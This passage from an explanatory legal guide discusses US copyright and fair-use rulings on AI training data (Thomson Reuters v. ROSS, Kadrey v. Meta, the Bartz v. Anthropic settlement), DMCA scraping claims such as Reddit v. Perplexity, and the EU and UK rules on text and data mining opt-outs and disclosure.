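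Advocates disagree about what *ROSS* means for generative AI. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance thinks its reasoning should worry developers (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Much depends on how a judge describes a model's purpose. Answering lawyers' questions looks much like the purpose of a headnote, while learning general patterns of language looks quite different. Developers that sell legal, medical or financial assistants make it easier for opponents to argue that a model serves the same purpose as the works it was trained on.

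The Authors Alliance, which supports wider access to authors' work, thinks the court was wrong about both fair use and merger (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea, because owning the sentence would in effect mean owning the idea. On a broad reading of that rule, copyright would not protect many short factual summaries. The Alliance may be right about headnotes that barely depart from the judge's words, but a buyer would be unwise to rely on an argument the court has just rejected.

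### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Meta won a case on quite different facts in June 2025. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued it for training its Llama models on their books, which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's purpose highly transformative, because people read books for entertainment or education, while Meta used them to build a tool that can edit text, translate and write code. He also thought it reasonable to copy whole books for that purpose.

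Most of the ruling concerns market effects. The authors claimed that Llama could reproduce their books, but it produced no more than about 50 words of any of them, even with prompts designed to extract the text. They also claimed that Meta had deprived them of licence fees, which Chhabria rejected as circular for reasons discussed below.

Chhabria thought a third argument, market dilution, was much stronger. A model trained on books can help people produce huge numbers of competing books, which may reduce sales of the originals even if the new books copy no sentences from them. Among biographies, for example, he thought a famous life of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known ones might lose theirs to cheap generated alternatives. He expected the argument to win many cases, but Meta won this one because the authors suing it had barely raised the argument and had offered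 no useful evidence for it.

His ruling protects Meta against those 13 authors but has little bearing on claims by others. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) makes the same point about both California decisions that month. In the other, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported, and rejected the dilution argument.

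Market dilution is hard to prove. Suppose sales of romance novels fall by 10% after chatbots become popular. Authors who sued would have to show that generated novels caused the fall, and that training on copyrighted novels made the model noticeably better at writing them. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could do nearly as well, the unlicensed copying caused little of the damage.

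Developers may hold the best evidence on that last question. A careful buyer tests how much a corpus improves a model before buying it. If the test shows that 50,000 romance novels greatly improve the model's romance writing, the novelists' lawyers will want to see the results, and in US litigation they can usually demand relevant documents. The buyer still needs the test to know what the corpus is worth, but the prospect of disclosure is a good reason for researchers to describe the results accurately and for counsel to know that they exist.

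### The Copyright Office and the OpenAI cases

The US Copyright Office released a pre-publication report on generative AI training in May 2025. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. It considered non-commercial research likely to be fair if the outputs don't reproduce the works, and considered fair use unlikely when a developer copies from pirate sources to generate content that competes with the originals, even though licences are reasonably available. Most commercial training falls between these two cases.

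The Office accepted market dilution as a form of harm, while admitting that this was uncharted territory. It also said that lost licence fees should count where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. If licensing is impractical for a kind of work, there is no licensing market to harm and the factor may favour the developer. Judges may find the Office's views persuasive but don't have to follow them.

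The next important ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling consolidated cases against OpenAI, several of which also name Microsoft as a defendant. The defendants have asked him to decide fair use by summary judgment, without a trial. According to the Copyright Alliance's brief, they argue that "fair use applies for all the same reasons" as in earlier technology cases. The Alliance responds that *Warhol* has undermined many of those cases and that the others involved different facts.

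Stein has to follow the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, and each side has a strong precedent there. OpenAI can cite the Google Books decision of 2015, which allowed Google to copy millions of whole books. The copyright owners can cite *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 decision against an oil company that photocopied journal articles for its scientists. The judges in *Texaco* counted lost licence fees as harm, partly because publishers had already set up a practical way for users to pay for such copies.

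Stein could decide for either side or send disputed facts to a jury. The losing side would probably appeal, so a buyer signing a three-year data contract now should expect the law to change before the contract ends.

### How a licensing market may weaken the defence

Judges hesitate to count lost licence fees as market harm because the argument can be circular. An owner has lost a fee only if the copier owed one, and the copier owed one only if the copying was not fair use. If every unpaid fee counted as market harm, the fourth fair use factor would always favour the owner.

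Courts that follow *Texaco* partly avoid this problem by counting fees only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Evidence of real deals therefore matters, and there is far more of it now than when Bibas first considered ROSS's case in 2023. The licensing section of the Copyright Alliance's brief cites seven deals, including Amazon's with *The New York Times* and OpenAI's 2023 deal with the publisher Axel Springer.

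A developer's purchases of training data can help copyright owners who sue it. News Corp's deal with OpenAI, for example, is some evidence that news publishers and AI companies can agree on a price. A developer that licenses several newspapers will find it harder to argue that licensing news was impractical if a newspaper it didn't pay sues.

Refusing to buy licences would not protect a company's fair-use argument, because a court can also look at other companies' deals. A licensed work needs no fair-use defence as long as the licence covers the use. For most buyers, that certainty should outweigh some weakening of their fair-use argument for unlicensed works, which is uncertain anyway.

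The terms of a licensing deal affect how strongly it supports the existence of a market for training rights. Getty Images' agreement with Perplexity, also cited in the brief, lets Perplexity display pictures in its search results. That shows a market for display rights, but is much weaker evidence of one for training rights. A buyer that is really paying for fast access, clean files or the right to show articles can ask for a contract that prices those things separately from training rights. The prices have to reflect what the buyer is really paying for, since a judge is unlikely to be persuaded by a contract that assigns $1 to training and $10m to file delivery.

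The strength of the argument also varies by type of work. Large news groups, record labels and picture agencies can license millions of items in one contract, but a buyer can license a million old forum posts that way only if the forum already has the right to license them on the writers' behalf. A buyer should assess the market for each source separately, just as it traces rights separately.

Asking for a licence carries less risk than it may seem to, because the Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that a refusal does not count against someone whose use is otherwise fair. After ROSS was refused a licence, its contractors copied the headnotes, and its staff tried to get into Westlaw through other people's accounts. The court in ROSS's case held those attempts against it to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use.

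### Which purchases look like ROSS

The table compares some common purchases with the decided cases. In each purchase, the buyer has no training licence from the owner of the underlying work.

| Purchase | Closest case | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal questions that a contractor adapted from a commercial database, for a legal assistant | *ROSS* | The product competes with the source, and the writers could have used free opinions |
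| News articles, for a service that answers questions about the news | *ROSS*, in part | Readers may use the service instead of the newspaper, although the system is generative |
| Novels and biographies of many kinds, for pretraining a general model | *Kadrey* | The purpose is new, but authors with evidence of dilution could still win |
| A replica of a workplace program, for a training environment | The software cases, in part | The model may need to learn how the program works, but not to see its maker's artwork or help pages |
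| A failed company's emails, with outside consultants' reports attached | None | The reports are unpublished, which counts against copying, though they may have little market to harm |

Commissioned expert work deserves the most attention, because buyers tend to assume that new work is safe. A doctor writing medical questions quickly may well adapt them from a subscription reference service. If the buyer then sells a medical assistant, the buyer has done most of what ROSS did. The buyer's specification should list the sources writers may use, bar writers from adapting commercial products that compete with the buyer's, and require them to record their sources for every item.

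The buyer can check a sample using Bibas's comparison of each question with the headnote and the court opinion. For example, a 20-word question contains 17 overlapping four-word runs. If 12 of them (71%) appear in the headnote but only two (12%) in the opinion, the question's writer probably worked from the headnote. If both shares are high, the writer and the headnote's editor may have quoted the same judge. Software that counts matching words will miss a close paraphrase, so a lawyer should also read the sampled items. The buyer should confirm that its subscription to the reference service allows this checking.

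ROSS could have spotted the problem by checking a small sample of the memos. If each of the 2,243 headnotes corresponds to a different memo, they account for about 9% of the 25,000 memos. A random sample of 50 would then have had a 99% chance of including at least one memo based on a headnote (1 − 0.91⁵⁰).

Writing the questions independently, from the opinion alone, might not have cost much either. If it took ten more minutes per memo at $60 an hour, it would have added $10 a memo, or $250,000 for all 25,000.

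## Pirated and scraped sources: US liability and what it costs

A developer can have a good fair-use defence for training on a book and still owe damages for how it got the book. US copyright law gives the owner a claim over each copy, so the developer may have to justify the copy it downloads and stores separately from the copy it trains on. Bypassing a website's barriers to collect text, or removing copyright notices from that text, can also be unlawful.

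Buying from a supplier doesn't remove these risks, because copyright infringement requires no intent and the buyer makes copies of its own.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on fair use on 23 June 2025, and his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) sets out the facts. Anthropic had asked for judgment without a trial, so Alsup accepted the plaintiffs' version of disputed facts.

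In early 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded the Books3 collection. That June he downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic knew the books were pirated. It later became wary of training on them "for legal reasons" but kept the files.

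In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, formerly of Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, let the talks lapse and started buying print books in bulk. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic stored the scans and the pirated files in one central library, and engineers chose books from it for training.

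Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use. He called the training highly transformative, and the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work. He also allowed the scanning, but on the narrower ground that Anthropic had paid for each print copy, replaced it with one digital copy and kept that copy inside the company.

Alsup refused to excuse the pirated library as fair use, finding that all four factors weighed against Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that it needed the files for training, and that if training was fair use, so were the steps leading to it. But it had never trained on some of the books, and it had kept others after deciding not to train on them again. Alsup concluded that Anthropic was using the files as a general research library, which it could have bought.

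Alsup doubted that a developer could ever lawfully pirate a book, train on it and immediately delete it, but he did not have to decide. Judge Chhabria was more lenient in *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. He judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, training, and held that fair use covered them. He left open a claim that Meta had also uploaded pirated books to other people, as file-sharing programs often do during a download. Both judges sat in the same California court, and neither ruling binds other courts.

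The part of Alsup's ruling that favoured Anthropic may not cover a buyer of scanned books, because his reasoning depended on one scan replacing one purchased book and staying inside the company. A supplier that scans a book and sells the file to five developers has made five extra copies. A buyer that wants to rely on the ruling should buy the print books itself and pay a contractor only to scan them.

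### The settlement

Alsup ordered a trial on the pirated copies and the damages, and in July 2025 he allowed the authors to sue on behalf of other copyright owners. The two sides settled before the trial, so no jury decided what Anthropic owed or whether it had infringed wilfully.

They filed their *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) on 5 September 2025, and Alsup gave preliminary approval later that month. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

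Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn plus interest in four instalments, two of $300m and two of $450m. The last is due in September 2027, or sooner if the company completes a large fundraising or stock-market listing. The settlement covers 482,460 books, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). That is $3,109 per book before costs. Anthropic downloaded far more files than that, about seven million. According to Publishers Weekly, the number of books covered is lower because many files were duplicates or not books, and many titles were missing from the US copyright register.

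Owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed books by April 2026. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6m. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) relays a calculation that the remaining sum comes to $3,127 for each claimed book. Authors and publishers usually split that amount equally if the publishing contract is still in force.

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, and to certify in writing that it had done so. It had 30 days from final judgment, which would put the deadline at 19 August 2026. It can keep its scans of purchased books. The agreement exempts files that Anthropic has a legal duty to preserve, which may apply here because about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own suits.

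The agreement does not require Anthropic to delete any model, and the judge rejected an objection asking for that. Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of its commercially released models. Alsup had found that engineers trained various models on parts of the pirated collections. Both can be true if Anthropic never released those models.

In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's copying of the listed books, up to 25 August 2025. They kept any claims about what Claude writes, and the agreement gives Anthropic no licence for future training. Owners of unlisted books kept all their claims.

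The settlement was still under appeal in early September 2026. Two sets of lawyers were challenging the division of fees, and a class member was appealing over the payouts and the exclusion of unregistered books. Under the agreement, an appeal only about fees does not delay payment to the owners, but the class member's appeal could.

### How damages add up

A copyright owner can ask for its actual losses plus the infringer's profits. If the owner registered the work in time, it can instead choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. A judge or jury sets the amount for each work, normally between $750 and $30,000. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The minimum can fall to $200 if the infringer proves that it did not know, and had no reason to know, that it was infringing.

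The award is per work, however many copies the infringer made. Anthropic had five pirated copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*, but they would have counted once.

Suppose a buyer trains on a corpus that contains 10,000 pirated books, all eligible for statutory damages.

| Amount per work | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2m | Lowest award for an innocent infringer |
| $750 | $7.5m | Ordinary minimum |
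| $3,000 | $30m | Roughly the *Bartz* settlement rate |
| $30,000 | $300m | Maximum without wilfulness |
| $150,000 | $1.5bn | Maximum for wilful infringement |

An owner can generally claim statutory damages only if they registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of publication. The *Bartz* settlement also required registration within five years of publication, because a court then presumes the facts on the certificate are true. An owner who registered too late has to prove a loss, which for a single pirated novel may be little more than its retail price. A buyer can estimate its exposure by searching the register for a sample of titles. Commercial books are often registered, but forum posts rarely are.

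Anthropic could have owed statutory damages of between $362m, at $750 for each of the 482,460 books, and $72bn, at $150,000 each. The company had good reason to avoid a trial, because a jury might have taken its chief executive's remark about avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog" as evidence that the infringement was wilful.

The authors had reasons to settle too. They could have lost at trial, and Anthropic had already asked an appeals court to undo the ruling that let them sue as a group. A huge award might also have been reduced or overturned, because courts worry that multiplying statutory damages across a large class can violate a defendant's due process rights.

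A simple example shows why settlements tend to fall well below the maximum award but above the minimum. Suppose both sides see a 30% chance that the owners get nothing, a 60% chance of $750 per work and a 10% chance of $30,000. The expected award is 0.6 × $750 + 0.1 × $30,000 = $3,450 per work. The small chance of a high award accounts for $3,000 of that, so evidence of wilfulness can raise the settlement price even if a jury would probably be lenient.

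Buying the books would have been far cheaper for Anthropic. At an assumed $20 to buy and scan each used copy, the 482,460 titles would have cost less than $10m.

If a suspiciously cheap corpus saves the buyer $2m over a licensed one but contains 10,000 eligible pirated books, a settlement at the *Bartz* rate would cost $30m. The expected cost exceeds the saving once the chance of such a settlement is above about 7%, not counting legal fees or retraining.

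### Scrapers and access controls

The way text is scraped can create a separate legal claim. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 bars circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and selling tools for doing so. Courts disagree about whether the plaintiff must also show a link to copyright infringement.

On 22 October 2025, Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, under this law. It alleges that Perplexity bought data from at least one of the three (Bloomberg Law, *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*, 2025). Reddit blocks scrapers on its own site, so the scraping companies allegedly collected its posts from Google's search results. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accuses them of disguising their programs as ordinary users and opening almost three billion results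 pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit also says it planted a test post that only Google could crawl, and that Perplexity's service repeated the post's contents within hours.

Perplexity replied in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that Reddit does not accuse it of scraping anything. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026), Perplexity also argued that nobody can be liable under this part of the DMCA for merely buying scraped data.

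On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed most of Reddit's case against Perplexity and the scrapers to continue. At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so he has not found that the defendants did what Reddit says.

Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), explains Engelmayer's reasoning. Google's SearchGuard system uses puzzles and other tests to keep automated programs away from its search results. The defendants argued that SearchGuard did not control access because any person can read the same results. Engelmayer disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents.

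He also found it plausible that Perplexity itself had circumvented SearchGuard, because Reddit alleges that Perplexity configured the searches and ran them with SerpApi's tool. The claim that the companies conspired to circumvent SearchGuard also survived, but he dismissed Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment because federal copyright law displaced them.

This leaves a buyer some room to argue that it only bought data. A developer that buys a finished archive and had no part in collecting it is in a better position than one that sends a scraper daily search terms. Still, the archive buyer could face a conspiracy claim if it agreed to the circumvention, and an ordinary copyright claim over its own copies. The contract and the instructions to the supplier will be important evidence of who controlled the collection.

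Other rulings have gone against website owners. A California judge dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi. Loeb & Loeb attribute Reddit's different result partly to its fuller account of its licensing terms with Google. Search Engine World's *Reddit’s DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google’s Earlier Loss* adds that the California court questioned whether Google could use the DMCA to protect results made up largely of public facts and other people's material. Reddit has a similar weakness because its users generally own their posts, although it also has tens of thousands of posts of its own.

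In December 2025 Judge Stein ruled in the OpenAI cases that ignoring robots.txt is not circumvention, as Sookman (2025) reports. A website's robots.txt file lists the pages crawlers should leave alone, but it doesn't block access to them. A buyer checking a supplier's collection log should therefore ask whether the supplier met any logins, puzzles or blocks, and how it got past them.

### Copyright notices and site terms

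The DMCA also protects information that identifies a work and its owner, such as the author's name, the title and the copyright notice. A person violates this rule by intentionally removing the information while knowing, or having reason to know, that the removal will help someone infringe or hide an infringement. Distributing copies can also be a violation if the distributor knows the information was removed.

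This is a practical problem in data cleaning, because the headers and footers that engineers delete often contain copyright notices. Stein's December ruling confirmed that claims over intentional removal can survive a motion to dismiss, but they often face legal obstacles. In 2024, another New York judge dismissed the news site Raw Story's claim against OpenAI because Raw Story had not shown a concrete injury.

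A buyer can reduce this risk cheaply by requiring the supplier to keep each item's original notices in a separate linked field. The buyer can then leave the notices out of the training text without losing them. This also makes it harder to argue that anyone removed them to hide copying.

Breach of a website's terms is a contract claim, so the website can usually bring it only against someone who accepted the terms. Meta lost such a claim against the scraping company Bright Data in January 2024, when a judge found that Meta's terms did not bar collecting public pages while logged out. In May 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed claims against Bright Data by the social network X, reasoning in part that X could not use contracts to create a private copyright system for its users' posts.

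A buyer that never visited the site has a further defence, but it can lose that defence if it supplied the accounts the scraper used or if the scraper acted as its agent. If the buyer knew about the terms and urged the supplier to ignore them, the site's operator might sue it for inducing the breach.

### Suits over news content

News Corp is suing the browser company Brave, and Tobitt lists a newer case against Brave by US newspapers including *The New York Times*. News Corp still has to prove that Brave scraped its articles and sold them to AI companies, and a win would not automatically make Brave's customers liable. Each customer could raise its own fair-use defence. But publishers can usually demand sales records during a lawsuit, so a case against a supplier can help them identify and sue its buyers.

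A group of Canadian news publishers has sued Anthropic. The *Bartz* settlement doesn't protect the company from this suit because it covers only listed books. A developer that settles with one kind of rights holder can expect other kinds to keep suing.

### What the buyer knew

Knowledge affects each of these claims differently. The table gives the general rules for a buyer in the United States.

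| Claim | What the owner must show about knowledge | Statutory damages |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Nothing, though wilfulness raises the maximum | $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if wilful |
| Circumventing an access control | No separate proof of bad intent | $200 to $2,500 per act |
| Removing copyright notices | Intentional removal, and reason to know that it would help or hide infringement | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation |
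| Breaching site terms | Acceptance of the terms | None, so the owner must prove its loss |

Owners generally don't need a registered copyright to bring the DMCA claims, which makes those claims attractive for web text. Damages are set per act, so if a court counted each of the three billion pages in Reddit's complaint as a separate act, even the minimum would come to about $600bn. No court is likely to award that much, but the two sides would fight over what counts as one act because the total depends on it.

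An infringer acts wilfully if it knows that it is infringing or recklessly disregards the risk. Courts also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. A buyer that fails to notice a problem is not wilfully blind, though it may still have been reckless.

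Suppose a supplier offers 100,000 recent novels for $1 each and won't name any publisher. A buyer that tells its staff not to check the titles against known pirate collections would look wilfully blind. A buyer that checks, finds thousands of matches and trains anyway is worse off, because its own report proves that it knew. If the buyer checks but the supplier deceives it with a convincing answer, the buyer is still liable for infringement but has a good argument against the higher maximum. Qualifying for the $200 minimum would be harder, because it is generally unavailable if the published copies the buyer used carried a copyright notice.

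Judge Alsup said that buying copies later would not absolve Anthropic of liability for books it had already pirated, though it might affect the size of the damages. A buyer that finds pirated books in a delivery should therefore isolate the files and call its lawyers before anyone trains on them. It should not delete anything until the lawyers have decided what it must keep as evidence.

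## Opt-outs and disclosure duties in the EU, the UK and elsewhere

A developer with a good fair-use defence in the United States may still infringe copyright elsewhere with the same data. The EU lets developers copy works for training unless the owner has opted out, and it requires them to publish a summary of what they trained on. UK law has no exception for commercial training, while Japan's exception is broader than the EU's. A country's copyright law generally applies to copying done there, so a buyer needs to know where its supplier downloaded the data and where the buyer itself will store and use it.

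### The EU exception, step by step

The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits copying for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to find such things as patterns and trends. Article 3 covers research organisations, and owners cannot opt out of it. Commercial developers have to use Article 4, which sets these conditions:

1. The developer copies the work for the purpose of text and data mining.
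2. It has lawful access to the work.
3. The owner has not reserved the right to mine it. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable.
4. The developer keeps the copies only for as long as the mining requires.

Under the exception, the developer does not have to pay or notify the owner. But if a source fails any of these conditions, the developer needs a licence or another exception for it.

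### Does training count as mining?

*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites, one of which reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The company claims that Google trained its Gemini models on the sites' articles and that Google's chatbot repeated them in its answers. A Budapest court referred the case in April 2025, and Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026.

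Szpunar thinks that the exception generally covers training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). However, he advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on these articles and because Like Company was relying on a special right of press publishers that covers only online uses. He does not think training is an online use. He warns in the introduction to *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional. His opinion does not bind the judges, and if they follow it they will decide the case without ruling on training.

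He thinks a chatbot's answers can infringe if it bypasses a paywall to fetch an article or copies the wording so closely that the user no longer needs the original. The chatbot may still repeat facts. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Like Company's own example probably fails this test, because Gemini's summary described a 25-metre dolphin pool that the article never mentioned.

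A German court has been stricter about what a model retains. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports that in November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found infringement in both the model and its outputs. The court held that the mining exception did not cover memorising and reproducing lyrics, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

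The Munich ruling and Szpunar's opinion can both be right, because the exception may allow a developer to copy lyrics for analysis, but not to distribute a model that has stored them. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of academics, similarly wrote that the exception could cover some parts of training but not every stage of a model's life cycle.

A buyer of song lyrics, poems or other short works should therefore remove duplicates, which make memorisation more likely, and test whether the trained model completes a work when given its first line. The Munich court accepted that a developer can't easily remove data from a trained model, but still held the developer responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests output filters, licences or retraining. A licence helps only if it covers enough uses.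 In its separate case against the music generator Suno, for example, GEMA wants fees for training, reproduction in outputs and what users do with the outputs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

### Lawful access and machine-readable opt-outs

In Szpunar's view, access is not lawful if the source is obviously illegal, such as a pirate library, or if the copying bypasses technical barriers. That is stricter than Judge Chhabria's ruling in the United States, which excused Meta's downloads from pirate libraries because they were for training.

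The main German case on opt-outs is *Kneschke v. LAION*. LAION is a non-profit association that published a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a description, but not the images themselves. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces the court's account of how LAION made the dataset. LAION took the links from an existing American dataset, downloaded the images, used software to check whether each one matched its description, and discarded poor matches.

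In 2021 LAION downloaded a preview of one of Robert Kneschke's photographs from a stock agency's website, whose terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued and lost, then lost again on appeal. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court held that LAION had copied the photograph but that both German exceptions for text and data mining permitted the copying. The court found that checking an image against its description already counted as analysis under the exceptions, so it did not need to decide whether later training would also qualify.

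The court also held that Kneschke had not shown that software in the second half of 2021 could read the agency's plain-English ban. That reasoning may not help a developer today, since language models now read website terms quite well. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt as an opt-out, including the Google-Extended setting, which lets a site refuse training by Google. He thinks ordinary terms of use may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand them.

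Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026 and will rule on 17 December. The court could decide the case on the research exception alone, in which case a commercial buyer would learn little about opt-outs.

Until a higher court settles the matter, a buyer would be wise to treat a written ban as an opt-out for any recent crawl. This may not cost much. If a corpus has 20 million pages at one cent each, and 8% come from sites that ban mining in their terms but not in robots.txt, dropping those 1.6 million pages removes $16,000 of a $200,000 purchase.

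Another weakness of robots.txt is that it applies to a website, not to a work. A photographer whose agency blocks crawlers may find the same picture on a blog that allows them, and often can't control the blog's file. The academics ask the EU to clarify who may opt out, where, when and with which technologies, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's summary, *European Copyright Society Opinion on Copyright and Generative AI* (2025). Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, also calls for standard machine-readable opt-outs. Meta funded Biga's work, but owners would benefit from a clear standard too. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to respect a shared robots.txt signal against training.

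### Can a buyer rely on a supplier's copies?

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive probably does not, by itself, cover the sale of training data. It lets a supplier make copies for mining but has no provision on selling them. The buyer also makes a new copy when it stores the delivery, and has to show that this copy meets the conditions too.

Suppose a supplier crawled a news site in March 2024, the site opted out in June 2025, and the buyer stored the articles in December 2026. It is unsettled whether the buyer may rely on the supplier's crawl date, so a cautious buyer checks each site's current opt-out status before accepting the files.

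LAION's dataset avoids part of this problem because it contains links to images rather than the images themselves. A developer that uses it downloads the images itself and can check for opt-outs then. The Hamburg court allowed LAION to make its results available to companies, but a company training a commercial model can't rely on LAION's research exception and still needs Article 4 or a licence for its own copies.

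### The AI Act's copyright policy

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. Companies that release models under free and open-source licences are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not from these two.

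The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10bn could owe up to €300m. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that mostly concerned delaying the rules for high-risk systems and did not remove either duty.

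The Act's preamble says that the copyright policy should apply wherever the training took place. That would stop a developer from avoiding EU opt-outs by training in a more permissive country. A preamble guides interpretation but can't create a duty on its own, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law can apply to copying done abroad.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they comply. Its copyright chapter has five commitments:

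1. Write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and assign responsibility for it.
2. Crawl only lawfully accessible content, which means not bypassing paywalls and excluding sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent commercial infringers.
3. Follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable opt-outs.
4. Take steps to prevent the model from producing infringing output.
5. Name a contact for rights holders and deal with their complaints.

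OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The crawling commitments cover a developer's own crawlers and any that others run on its behalf. An earlier draft would also have required developers to seek information about datasets that third parties had crawled, but the final code dropped this requirement. Buying a ready-made scrape still carries legal risk, because the Act and the directive apply to it.

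### What the public summary says about purchases

The Commission's template for the summary, also published in July 2025, includes several questions about purchased data. The Commission tried to give rights holders useful information without making developers reveal trade secrets, so most of the answers can be quite general.

| Field | What the developer publishes | What it needs from a supplier |
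|---|---|---|
| Size and type of data | A broad size range for text, images, audio and video, with a description of the content and languages | Counts in each medium, and the languages |
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, meaning more than 3% of the public datasets used in that medium | The names of any public datasets inside the delivery |
| Data licensed by rights holders or their representatives | Whether such deals exist, and for which media | Proof that the seller is a rights holder or represents one |
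| Private data from other third parties | Whether it has any, and for which media, with the names of publicly known datasets and a general description of the rest | A description that the buyer may publish |
| Scraped data | Crawler names, collection dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The same details, if the supplier crawled on the buyer's behalf |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, if they are on the market | Each model's name and version |
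| Opt-outs and illegal content | The measures the developer took | The supplier's filtering methods and logs |

The third and fourth rows treat similar purchases differently, though neither requires the developer to disclose the price. If a newspaper group licenses its own archive, the developer only has to confirm that it has such licences and name the medium. If a broker sells a collection without representing the rights holders, the developer has to describe the data, and must name the collection if it is publicly known.

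What a buyer must disclose also depends on who ordered the crawl. If a supplier crawls 50,000 domains on the buyer's behalf, the buyer has to list the top 5,000. Smaller companies list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If the supplier had already collected the same data and sold it to several customers, the dataset would seem to count as private third-party data, which requires no list of domains. A buyer should not disguise a commissioned crawl as a ready-made dataset to avoid listing domains.

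The published disclosures reveal little about purchases. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 and the summary for Apertus, a Swiss public model, are fairly detailed, but both models depend on public datasets. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4, which is separate from the EU summary, listed non-public data from third parties and data from labelling services and paid contractors. It did not name the suppliers or disclose whose work Anthropic had bought or how much.

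Developers must update the summary when they train a model further on new data, normally every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Data bought after a model's release may therefore require a new entry.

### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU without adopting Article 4. Its text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works in the UK to train a commercial model generally needs a licence.

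*Getty Images v. Stability AI* was expected to test this. Getty accused Stability of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. During the 2025 trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training happened in the UK. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs.

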